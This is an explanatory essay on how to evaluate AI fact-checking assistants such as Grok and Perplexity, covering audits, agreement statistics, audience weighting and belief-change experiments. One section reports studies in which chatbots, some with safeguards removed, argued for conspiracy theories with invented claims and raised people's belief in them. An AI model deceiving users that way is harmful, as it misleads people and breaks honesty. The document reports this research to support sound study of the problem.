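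Sharing seems closer to belief, but people often share claims for reasons other than believing them. Gawronski and colleagues describe a study in which Americans judged quite accurately whether political claims were true, yet were about as willing to share the false ones as the true ones. In the experiment by Jaidka and colleagues, a chatbot, a written fact-check and a bare list of links all reduced people's willingness to share false claims by about the same amount, but only the chatbot detectably improved their judgements of accuracy. Sharing is worth measuring because it affects what other people see, but an evaluator can't infer from it what the sharer believes.

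### Accuracy with the assistant and without it

A person who has just read the assistant's answer may do well on a test because the answer is still on the screen. An evaluator should therefore report users' accuracy with the assistant separately from their accuracy on new claims without it, since an assistant could improve one and reduce the other.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people from the United States and Britain over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

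With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points. On the new items, which participants judged without help, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Nearly all of this decline was on fake items.

The first figure probably overstates the chatbot's benefit. Before the study, Rani and colleagues tested it on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong, so participants could nearly always trust its answers. When participants started with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations. If they were as willing to follow bad advice, including those six items would have reduced the benefit.

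The second figure is much weaker evidence that chatbots damage people's judgement. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in the study went without AI, so people who never used the chatbot might have done worse after four weeks of tests too, perhaps because they became bored and careless. The researchers also divided only 49 items among the three sessions, and their analysis adjusted for differences between participants but not between items. A harder batch of fakes in week four would look like a loss of skill. Because 38 of the 105 people recruited dropped out or failed attention checks, the results describe only the more persistent and attentive of those who signed up.

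Accuracy at the start of each session, before participants had talked to the chatbot that day, is a better indicator of lasting damage. It fell by only 6.8 points between the first session and the last, with a 95% interval from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. Rani and colleagues suggest that some of the larger decline reflected fatigue or short-term dependence right after using the AI, and that people partly recovered between sessions. That explanation seems more reasonable than a permanent loss of skill.

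Unlike this study, the experiment by Jaidka and colleagues had a control group. They randomly assigned about 4,300 people in the United States, India and Singapore to one of four conditions: unrelated news, links to sources, a written explanation, or a chatbot that asked questions before giving its verdict. The items paired real photographs with false captions. One used a picture of a 2020 parade in Ohio to support a claim about Amish voters registering in Pennsylvania in 2024.

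Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group scored 3.27 on a five-point accuracy scale and the control group scored 3.21, a small but statistically significant difference (0.097 standard deviations). A week later, without the chatbot, the change in its users' scores was 0.10 points worse than the change in the control group's. The researchers conclude that the chatbot taught no lasting skill and that its benefit may have reversed.

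The data can't settle that, because the 95% interval for the later change runs from about −0.22 to +0.02. That range includes zero, which would mean that the early gain survived intact; about −0.06, which would mean that it disappeared; and larger losses, which would leave chatbot users worse off than people who never had the chatbot. The case for harm depends largely on India, where the estimated decline was about three times as large when the researchers measured it from each person's last false item instead of the average of all items. Yet their test found no evidence that the effect differed between countries.

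Neither study found that talking to a chatbot makes people better at judging news on their own. The three-country result is also some evidence that having the chatbot ask guiding questions is not an easy remedy. Rani and colleagues found that people whose chatbot asked such questions tended to do better afterwards, but Jaidka and colleagues built their chatbot around them and found no lasting benefit. However, a single conversation may be too little practice, and both studies used models from 2024. A stronger test would combine the repeated use in the four-week study with the randomly assigned control group in the three-country one, and would show every group the same items.

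It would also have to be large, because even a slight loss of unaided skill could cancel out the assistant's benefit. Suppose a user asks the assistant about one claim in every twenty and judges the other nineteen alone. If her accuracy on each of those nineteen falls by just over one point, the loss cancels out a gain of 21 points on the claim she asks about. The margin of error in the three-country follow-up was about 3% of the width of its scale, so a loss of that size could easily go unnoticed.

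## Checking what the assistant says and who sees it

Before measuring how much an assistant changes beliefs, an evaluator should find out what it says and how many people see it. An audit grades a sample of the assistant's answers. It can't show what anyone believed afterwards, but it costs less than a large experiment and helps evaluators design one. If most of the assistant's mistakes concern videos of wars, for example, an experiment that uses only text claims about vaccines will miss them.

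### Sampling and grading real answers

The audit should start with requests that users made, because questions that researchers write may be harder or easier. An evaluator who searches only for obvious phrases could miss most of these requests. Indicator reports an early count of 447,083 posts that tagged Grok to ask for a fact-check, but an estimate of almost 1.4 million once the researchers included other ways of asking and requests to Perplexity.

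Some requests aren't sincere. Wack and Warren classified 24.4% of the requests in their collection as rhetorical or as containing no question, such as when someone tags Grok to mock the author of a post. It makes sense to mark these requests but keep them, because other readers can see the answers and may take them seriously.

The evaluator also has to save the answers quickly. Wack and Warren studied requests from January and February 2026, and 11.5% of the posts in question were no longer available by August. They recovered Grok's reply to only about three-quarters of the requests. Bobek and colleagues began with 452,045 posts and ended with 169,137 complete exchanges, partly because of deleted posts and restricted accounts. If people tend to delete posts that Grok has exposed as false, the surviving sample will contain too few of Grok's successes. Asking the assistant the same questions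 later doesn't solve this, because it may give different answers.

Grading an answer requires judging what it asserts and whether that is right. Even the first judgment can be difficult. For Wack and Warren, two people sorted 100 of Grok's replies by whether Grok called a post true, false or mixed, or declined to judge it. They chose the same category 84% of the time. Where both saw a clear verdict of true or false, they agreed on 99%, so nearly all the disagreement came from replies that one of them considered mixed. Grok gave a mixed verdict on a fifth of the posts it answered about. Evaluators should decide in advance how to score "partly true", because the choice could change the result.

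For the second judgment, raters should assess the claim before they read the assistant's answer, as with the answer key for a belief test. They shouldn't know which assistant wrote the answer or what the other raters decided. Having several raters for each claim lets the evaluator measure how often competent people disagree. The assistant's score is hard to interpret without that measurement.

Finally, the evaluator should record when the assistant answered and, if possible, which version was running, because xAI can change Grok without telling anyone. The date matters even when the model stays the same. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts how often Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service. The number rose from three on 27 February to 147 the next day, when the war in Iran began, and 214 the day after. Many of these replies concerned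 a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab. Some posts claimed that footage of the school came from Afghanistan or Pakistan, but Factnameh traced key videos to Minab, and Grok cited its findings. Someone who asked Grok before Factnameh published them could have received a different answer.

ASL19 counted citations, not correct answers, and it notes that Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material. *Do Androids Dream of Corrective Tweets?*, a conference paper, provides more direct evidence. It finds that Grok is least accurate when misinformation first appears and becomes more accurate as experts weigh in. An audit that asks the assistant today about last month's claims will therefore probably overstate how accurate its answers were for the first people who asked.

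### Grok and Perplexity against fact-checkers

For *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand tried to collect every English-language fact-checking request to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. The February 2026 version of their paper reports 1,671,841 requests, 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Most were about politics, economics and current events.

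People who ask Grok for checks lean Republican and those who ask Perplexity lean Democratic, but people in both parties were more likely to request checks of posts by Republicans. Both bots were also more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier studies with professional fact-checkers and with crowds found the same pattern. This pattern alone doesn't show how often each party's supporters post false claims, because the bots judged only posts that someone chose to question.

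To check the bots' ratings, the researchers compared them with those of human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Grok's agreement rate would equal its accuracy only if the fact-checkers were always right, and they can't all have been, since they disagreed with one another on more than a third of their comparisons.

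A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each post is true, mixed or false, that every rater errs independently, and that errors fall equally on the two wrong answers. If a fact-checker is right with probability f, two of them agree when both are right or when both make the same mistake:

Agreement between fact-checkers = f² + (1 − f)² / 2

Setting this to 0.64 gives f ≈ 0.79. So even a bot that was always right would agree with these fact-checkers only 79% of the time. A bot that is right with probability b agrees with a fact-checker at this rate:

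Agreement between bot and fact-checker = f × b + (1 − f)(1 − b) / 2

Setting this to 0.545 gives b ≈ 0.65, so under these assumptions Grok would be right about 65% of the time. The assumptions could easily be wrong, though. If Grok and the fact-checkers relied on the same mistaken news report, they would agree but both be wrong, so Grok's true accuracy could be lower than its agreement rate.

The estimate also depends on the sample. Wack and Warren describe a newer version of the paper, from September 2026, titled *Fact-checking using AI*, that counts 1,555,275 requests. On 188 posts that three hired professionals rated, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap between Grok and the humans shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4, more because the humans agreed less than because Grok agreed more. Under the same model,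 estimated accuracy is now 73% for Grok and 75% for a fact-checker. The newer figure is for Grok-3 specifically, so it may not describe quite the same set of answers as the older one.

Agreement also depends on how many verdicts are possible. In the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to just over half of the posts that both had rated. When Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge a sample of posts from early 2026, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. The models had changed in the meantime, but much of the increase in agreement probably comes from leaving out posts on which Grok gave a mixed verdict or Perplexity gave no verdict.

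Community Notes are a poor answer key for similar reasons. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* cites a finding that the bots called true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading. Some of those verdicts may not be errors, because a true post can still mislead. Wack and Warren found that 37.4% of the notes displayed on posts Grok had judged true objected to framing, missing context, outdated information or minor details without disputing the central claim. The notes are also not fully independent of Grok. In the sample for *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2.6% of human-written notes linked to Grok's account on X.

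An agreement rate also treats all disagreements alike. Calling a false claim true will usually do more damage than calling it mixed, so auditors should publish the full table comparing the assistant's verdicts with the raters'. The table would also show whether the assistant errs mainly by endorsing false claims or by rejecting true ones.

In the February version, the researchers also put questions to Grok through its API, the interface that software developers use. These answers agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot's did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. The public bot may have run a different model or followed different instructions, such as to keep its replies short. If the researchers queried the API long after users had asked the bot, later news coverage could also explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, an audit that used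 only the API would have made Grok look better than the product people on X were using.

Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Seeing a fact-check from one of the bots made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When the researchers disclosed which bot had written the fact-check, responses to Grok, but not to Perplexity, split along party lines.

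Grok's name always appears on its public replies, so we should expect the polarised response on X. An experiment that hid the name could still measure how persuasive the text is, but not predict how much Grok would change the beliefs of Republicans and Democrats. The researchers also showed participants the fact-checks, whereas on X most people who see a false post may never see Grok's reply to it.

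### How many people see the answers

Bobek and colleagues studied the first twelve weeks of tagging Grok, from 7 March to 28 May 2025. Of the prompts in their 169,137 exchanges, 17.8% were requests to verify something. Renault and colleagues found less than half that share, 7.6%, but their data cover only English, run until September and include Perplexity. Kinds of request are also hard to tell apart. Bobek and colleagues used a language model to sort the prompts, and two research assistants who checked a sample agreed with each other substantially but far from perfectly.

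The largest group, 36.6%, asked for other information, such as who was in a picture or where a surname came from. These answers can change beliefs too, so an audit limited to "is this true?" questions would miss much of what Grok tells people.

Roughly three-quarters of users asked Grok only once, so any effect on their own beliefs comes from a single answer, and Grok is unlikely to have changed their habits. But the study covers the weeks just after launch, when many people were presumably trying the feature out.

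Grok's main advantage over Community Notes is speed. It replied within a median of 2.68 minutes, and Wack and Warren put the median at 59 seconds by early 2026. Bobek and colleagues found that for 85.7% of posts that eventually displayed a note, someone had called on Grok before the note appeared. That figure doesn't show whether Grok's answer was right or whether many people read it. But users typically asked Grok to verify a post about six hours after it went up, by which time many people may have read the claim and moved on.

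The typical answer also had a small audience, with a median of 44 impressions (appearances on a screen) and no likes, reposts or replies. But the assistant's net effect on how well informed users are depends on the total audience, which can't be calculated from a median.

If 99 of 100 replies get 44 views each and the other gets 100,000, the median is 44, and multiplying it by 100 gives 4,400 views. The actual total is 104,356, almost 24 times as many. Multiplying the mean, about 1,044, by the number of replies gives the right total, because the mean is the total divided by that number. Few distributions are this lopsided, but on social media a few posts usually get far more views than the rest.

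The same example shows why accuracy needs weighting by audience. If Grok gets the 99 obscure replies right and the viral one wrong, its accuracy is 99% per reply but only about 4% per view. Both figures are useful because the first describes what askers receive and the second is closer to what bystanders see.

A simple random sample estimates the mean poorly here, because the estimate depends on whether the sample happens to include one of the few viral replies. An evaluator can instead grade all of the most-viewed replies, draw a random sample of the rest, and weight the two groups to match the platform. Weighting by popularity won't always change the result much. When Wack and Warren weighted posts by likes, the share that Grok judged true fell only from 51.4% to 50.7%.

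Even the correct total overstates the number of readers, since one person can generate several impressions and many people scroll past without reading. It also leaves out anyone who sees the answer in a screenshot. The size of the original post's audience matters too. If a false post gets a million views and Grok's correction gets 1,000, the correction reached at most 0.1% as many people as the post did, assuming one view per person.

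To audit a private assistant such as Meta AI in WhatsApp, an evaluator would have to ask users to donate their conversations or get the data from Meta. People who agree to share their chats may ask different questions from those who refuse, and they may become more careful once they know someone is reading.

### Why recent audits reach different results

In August 2026, Full Fact concluded from its list of errors that nobody can rely on chatbots to check facts, particularly during breaking news. The same month, Huo (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR, in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, that popular chatbots had done surprisingly well. Both results may be right, because the two audits covered different questions.

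Full Fact's reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to the models just before publishing an article, so the models had to answer without Full Fact's own debunking. The reporters asked again once the articles appeared. Full Fact lists 33 errors from the first round and six from the second. One entry can cover several models, so a fake picture of a Ryanair window counts once even though Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all called it real.

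Of the 33 first-round errors, 27 concerned pictures or videos, but Wack and Warren found that only 5% of the requests Grok answered on X were about whether an image or video was authentic. Full Fact's list is therefore good evidence of how chatbots fail on misleading images, but it provides little evidence of how often they fail on the questions people usually ask.

The companies objected to the use of the API, and OpenAI also pointed out that Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts, not the underlying images or videos. This seems important because a model that can't open a link may have to guess what the post shows. But a user who pastes a link into a chatbot could have the same problem, so the test isn't necessarily unrealistic.

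Google said the Gemini models were out of date, which is only a partial answer because one of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also made errors and belongs to what Full Fact describes as Google's most recent generation. The model called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, and repeated this after Full Fact had published its article. Google's retest on its own website can't show what answer someone would have got there on the first day, because Google ran it after Full Fact had got in touch about the results, when articles debunking the claims were already online.

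Testing Grok through the API might have hidden some errors, since Renault and colleagues found that the API version agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot did. An evaluator can check whether an assistant's API and public versions differ by asking both the same questions at the same time.

NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, and built its questions from false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked these narratives, and they repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. A propaganda narrative that has circulated for some time has probably attracted rebuttals that a chatbot can find, whereas Full Fact's claims were often only days or hours old. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots, so an evaluator can't judge an embedded feature by testing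 the same company's standalone chatbot.

NewsGuard's own regular audit gives a less flattering picture of chatbots. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 of them, including Grok and Meta AI, on ten false claims in the news, and they repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that its prompts represent three kinds of user, some of whom ask leading questions or try to produce propaganda. An invented example shows how much the mix of prompts can matter:

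| Type of prompt | Assistant repeats the false claim | Share of prompts in the audit | Share of prompts from real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 5% | one-third | 90% |
| Leading question | 20% | one-third | 9% |
| Request to write propaganda | 50% | one-third | 1% |
| **Average** | | **25%** | **6.8%** |

The assistant behaves identically in both columns, yet one average is almost four times the other. The audit's figure is useful to a company that wants to find weaknesses, but estimates of effects on beliefs should use the average for real users. Either way, propaganda requests need separate treatment, because the person who makes one usually isn't misinformed by the answer and the harm depends on how many other people later read the text.

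The mix of true and false claims affects audit scores just as it affects tests of belief. Wack and Warren calculate that 8% of the claims in a collection of reports from 39 fact-checking organisations received a verdict of true. Suppose that an assistant is right about 95% of false claims but only 70% of true ones, because it too readily judges claims false. It would score 93% on a sample with the fact-checkers' mix, but 82.5% on a sample in which half of the claims are true, as Grok's verdicts suggest is the case for the posts people question on X.

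The scoring scale can matter as much as the questions. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from the US fact-checker PolitiFact. The models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact had given each claim. A model that calls a claim false when PolitiFact rated it "Pants on Fire" gets the rating wrong but does not mislead users about whether the claim is true.

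### Asking X's users to judge

Professional fact-checkers are slow and expensive, so it would help if a platform's own users could do some of the grading. Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker tried this with AI-written Community Notes in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, using Grok to search for evidence and an OpenAI model to write the notes. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings from Community Notes volunteers to compare these notes with 1,332 human-written ones on the same posts.

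X displayed 18.02% of the human notes and 13.07% of the AI notes, but this gap may not mean that the humans did better. People could write about a post at once, whereas X let AI systems do so only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. Earlier notes have more time to collect ratings, and the median human note received 51, compared with 22 for the median AI note.

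X's algorithm puts notes with few ratings at a disadvantage, because it pulls every note's score towards zero and only a large number of ratings can overcome this. As a simplified example, if X added 20 ratings of zero to each note before taking the average, two notes whose real ratings both averaged 0.6 would score 0.43 with 51 ratings and 0.31 with 22. If the threshold for display were 0.4, X would show only the note with 51 ratings.

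Li and Bakker dealt with this in two ways. They first analysed the individual ratings, which run from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", instead of the final scores. Politically neutral raters rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. Li and Bakker conclude that the AI's advantage extends across the political spectrum, but when they sorted raters into three groups, the estimated advantage was similar among neutral and left-leaning raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

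They then recalculated the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a given post, so the same people rated all the notes on it. The AI notes again did better, with an average score of 0.21 against 0.18 for the human notes. This comparison is fairer, but the raters weren't blind, because X labels AI notes, and someone who read the human note first may have judged the AI note by what it added. The advantage was also small. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time, the AI note was rated higher 15.8% of the time, and the human note was rated higher 13.2% of the time.

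None of this shows that the AI notes were more accurate. Raters can call a note helpful because it is clear, polite and well sourced, without noticing that it is wrong. They can also give reasons for their ratings, and these suggest that the AI's advantage came largely from sources and tone. On posts with both kinds of note, raters praised the sources of AI notes more often than those of human notes (58.2% against 51.2%), and raters with criticisms were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). But raters with criticisms marked the two kinds as "incorrect" about equally often (24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human ones, which was not a statistically significant difference).

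They were also more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The AI had little or no detectable advantage on posts about AI-generated content, the kind of material behind many of the errors on Full Fact's list.

To learn whether the notes are true, an evaluator would still need fact-checkers to grade a random sample without knowing who wrote each one. The sample should include notes that X never displayed, since raters may have rejected some accurate notes because they disliked what the notes said.

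## Experiments on how answers change beliefs

An audit shows what the assistant tells people and how many see it. To measure how much an answer changes readers' beliefs, researchers usually run a survey experiment. Participants first rate how likely a claim is to be true. The researchers then randomly assign some of them to read an answer or talk to a chatbot about the claim, and the rest to do something unrelated. Everyone rates the claim again immediately afterward and, in the better studies, once more some weeks later.

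Suppose belief in a false claim falls from 60 to 45 among people who read the answer, and from 60 to 57 among people who read about gardening. The answer lowers belief by 12 points, not 15, because belief would have fallen by 3 points anyway. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the first rating isn't strictly necessary. But people's initial beliefs vary widely, and adjusting for them makes the estimate more precise.

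Experiments that assign people to read an answer measure its effect on those people, but not who would have asked for one, or about what. On X, people who feel sure about a post have little reason to tag Grok. The average effect in an experiment probably understates the effect on those who do tag it if they are in real doubt, and probably overstates it if they mostly want to win an argument.

### Why a fact-checker that caught 90% of false headlines didn't help

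In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 under each one, and some saw a fact-check written by a person. They asked one group whether they believed the headlines and another whether they would share them, because thinking about accuracy can change what people are willing to share.

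The experiment began in March 2023 with a model that is now obsolete, so the model's error rates are a poor guide to those of current assistants. The experiment still shows that a model can identify most false headlines without improving people's discernment, meaning their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. ChatGPT correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and was unsure about the other two. Yet discernment was 4.5 points lower among people who saw its fact-checks than among people who saw only headlines (95% interval from 10.0 points lower to 0.9 points higher). Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points.

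To see what happened, it helps to split the effect by type of answer:

Effect on belief = sum over answer types of (share of claims that get this type of answer × change in belief that it causes)

The evaluator calculates this separately for true and false claims, then subtracts the result for false claims from the result for true ones to get the effect on discernment. ChatGPT confirmed only 3 of the 20 true headlines, wrongly called 4 of them false, and was unsure about 13. DeVerna and colleagues report statistically significant changes in belief for two types of answer, and subtraction gives the combined contribution of the others:

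| Headlines and answers | Share of true or false headlines | Change in belief | Contribution to discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called false | 20% | −12.75 | −2.55 |
| False, ChatGPT unsure | 10% | +9.12 | −0.91 |
| All other combinations | | | −1.04 |
| **Total** | | | **−4.50** |

Six of the 40 headlines therefore account for about three-quarters of the estimated loss. The total could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero, but the two changes in the top rows are harder to attribute to chance.

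The human fact-checks help explain why ChatGPT's 18 correct debunkings achieved so little. These fact-checks gave the right verdict every time, and they raised belief in true headlines by 15.6 points. That leaves only about 2.4 points of their effect on discernment to come from reduced belief in false headlines. So most of the possible benefit lay in confirming true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely did. (The comparison with humans is less secure than the rest. The researchers collected those data a year or more later, at the request of reviewers, and the human fact-checks also told readers whether the publisher was trustworthy.)

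An evaluator can use the same formula to estimate how a better model would affect beliefs, taking the share of each kind of answer from an audit and the belief changes from an experiment. For example, an assistant might confirm 75% of true headlines, wrongly reject 10% and be unsure about 15%. If its confirmations raise belief as much as the human ones did, its wrong rejections lower belief as much as ChatGPT's did, and its unsure answers have no effect, belief in true headlines would rise by 0.75 × 15.63 − 0.10 × 12.75, or about 10 points. The failure in 2023 is therefore a poor reason to expect a current assistant to fail.

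However, the estimates of belief change are rough. The estimate for wrong rejections is based on four headlines, and the one for unsure answers to false claims on two. Wording probably matters too. ChatGPT's unsure answers often began with "It is possible that", which a reader could easily take as mild support. An assistant that wrote "I found no evidence for this" might have a different effect.

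DeVerna and colleagues also let some participants choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdict on each headline by clicking a button. About half of them opened nearly all the verdicts, and the other half opened few. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, people who opened the verdict believed the headline 29 points more often than people who didn't. Participants randomly assigned to see every verdict showed no such effect, so the more plausible explanation is that people who had the choice opened verdicts on headlines they already believed, hoping for confirmation, and then ignored the answer. If users of X do the same, a correct answer could affect askers less than it affects people who have no choice about reading it.

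### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Much of the optimism about using chatbots to debunk false beliefs goes back to *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk some of them out of it in a three-round conversation lasting about eight minutes, while others discussed a neutral topic with the model.

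In the first of two experiments, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral chat did, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The paper reports a total of 2,190 participants and an average fall of about 20% from their starting level of belief. After the conversation in the first experiment, 27.4% of participants had dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The remaining participants, nearly three-quarters, still thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as false.

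The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment after ten days and again after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation, although the effects of persuasion usually fade. Even if the 14% who didn't return had gone back to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan announced for the journal *Science* that Costello and colleagues had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that their public dataset contained stray rows from a coding error. In September 2026, they posted corrected data with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and they still report a fall in belief of about 20% that lasts two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist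 Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The finding therefore looks sound, though the exact figures in the original paper should be treated with some caution.

The experiment covers only a small part of what an evaluator needs to know. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false. The participants were people who believed a conspiracy theory, and the researchers had told the model to argue against it. In terms of the decomposition, the experiment estimates the effect of one type of answer, an accurate rebuttal of a claim that is probably false. It doesn't show what happens when the model is wrong, or whether the model makes people doubt true claims.

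Most answers on a platform are also much shorter than an eight-minute conversation, and it is unclear how much this matters. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. A tailored conversation reduced their confidence in these claims more than simply telling them the claims were incorrect. This suggests that a public reply of little more than "false" will change beliefs less than the dialogue studies imply.

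But the advantage may come from the information in a conversation rather than the back-and-forth. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave American voters either a short AI-written article or a chatbot conversation with closely matched content, shortly before the 2024 election. Both reduced belief in election rumours by similar amounts, and the reduction persisted when the researchers contacted participants again after the vote. Only 10% of participants were assigned to the article, so the study could have missed a modest difference between the two formats. If the information accounts for most of the effect, a bystander who reads a well-sourced reply on X could benefit nearly as much as someone who talks to the assistant.

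Old conspiracy theories are also easier for a model to handle than breaking news. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can counter conspiracy theories while they are still emerging. However, the researchers designed that chatbot for debunking, and a general-purpose assistant may have less information to draw on.

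### When the model argues for the falsehood

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could also promote conspiracy theories in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, having rated it between 25 and 75 on the same scale. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. In most of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to make things up. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false, so arguing for them nearly always meant misleading people.

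| Model | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

On average, the model was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth, although it produced large changes of mind somewhat more often. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. But participants rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and found it more collaborative, so an evaluator can't rely on users to notice that something is wrong.

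Unlike the 2024 study, these experiments had no group that discussed something else, because such groups had barely changed their beliefs in earlier work. If belief would have drifted down by one point anyway, the true effect of arguing against a theory is one point smaller than the table shows, and the true effect of arguing for it is one point larger. Any drift therefore shifts the comparison between truth and falsehood by twice the size of the drift. The total distance between the two groups, almost 26 points in the first row, doesn't depend on drift.

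The instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the misleading effect by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In about 15% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory instead. Costello and colleagues ran this experiment on a separately recruited sample, so the reduction does not come from a randomised comparison. But they randomly assigned people within that sample to the two sides, and the gap between 11.0 and 4.6 is clear.

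The remaining 4.6 points are a problem for anyone who grades answers sentence by sentence, because a model can mislead with true statements by picking suggestive facts and omitting the context that explains them. Such an answer would pass a check of each separate claim, so graders should also judge the conclusion an ordinary reader would draw from it.

Among the newer models, only GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory, and belief fell by 14 points among people assigned to that condition. The other models generally complied, so how much damage an assistant can do depends partly on its developer's choices.

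These results are best read as an upper range for the damage from one wrong answer. Grok's ordinary mistakes aren't attempts to persuade, and a wrong sentence in a short reply probably changes belief less than several minutes of determined argument. The experiments also don't measure how often an embedded assistant misleads people in practice, so the evaluator has to combine their results with the error rate from an audit.

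Corrections worked well. Participants misled by the first chatbot were told that it might have used false information, and a second chatbot then rebutted its claims. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. On a platform, though, few people who receive a wrong answer will get a tailored correction minutes later.

The researchers also asked some participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. After a debunking conversation, the share who would publicly support the theory fell by about 24 percentage points. After Grok 4 had argued for the theory, that share rose by 8.5 points, which was not statistically significant. People may therefore be more cautious about what they post than about what they privately believe. If this holds on real platforms, readers will pass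 on wrong answers less than the change in their beliefs suggests.

### Whether more persuasive models are less accurate

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 AI models, covering 707 political issues. The experiments measured how much participants agreed with political opinions, which can't be marked right or wrong, so the results don't show whether anyone became better informed. The researchers also used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and its ratings closely tracked those of professional fact-checkers.

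The most effective instruction, to supply many facts and pieces of evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. It also made some models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

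The tendency for more persuasive models to be less accurate has exceptions. Among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. One additional training method raised accuracy by almost 5 points without changing persuasiveness. Telling a model to use fabricated information didn't make it more persuasive. False claims therefore seem to be more a by-product of making many claims than the reason people change their minds. This fits the earlier finding that debunking conversations work less well without facts.

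Combining measurements from different versions of an assistant can mislead an evaluator. If a company retrains its assistant to be more convincing, each answer may change users' beliefs more while accuracy falls. An evaluator who combines accuracy from last year's audit with belief changes from this year's experiment could then infer a large benefit that neither version provides.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. This seems to conflict with the election experiment, where articles and chatbots had similar results. The reason may be that Linegar and colleagues kept the information nearly the same in both formats, while a free conversation can include many more facts than a 200-word message.

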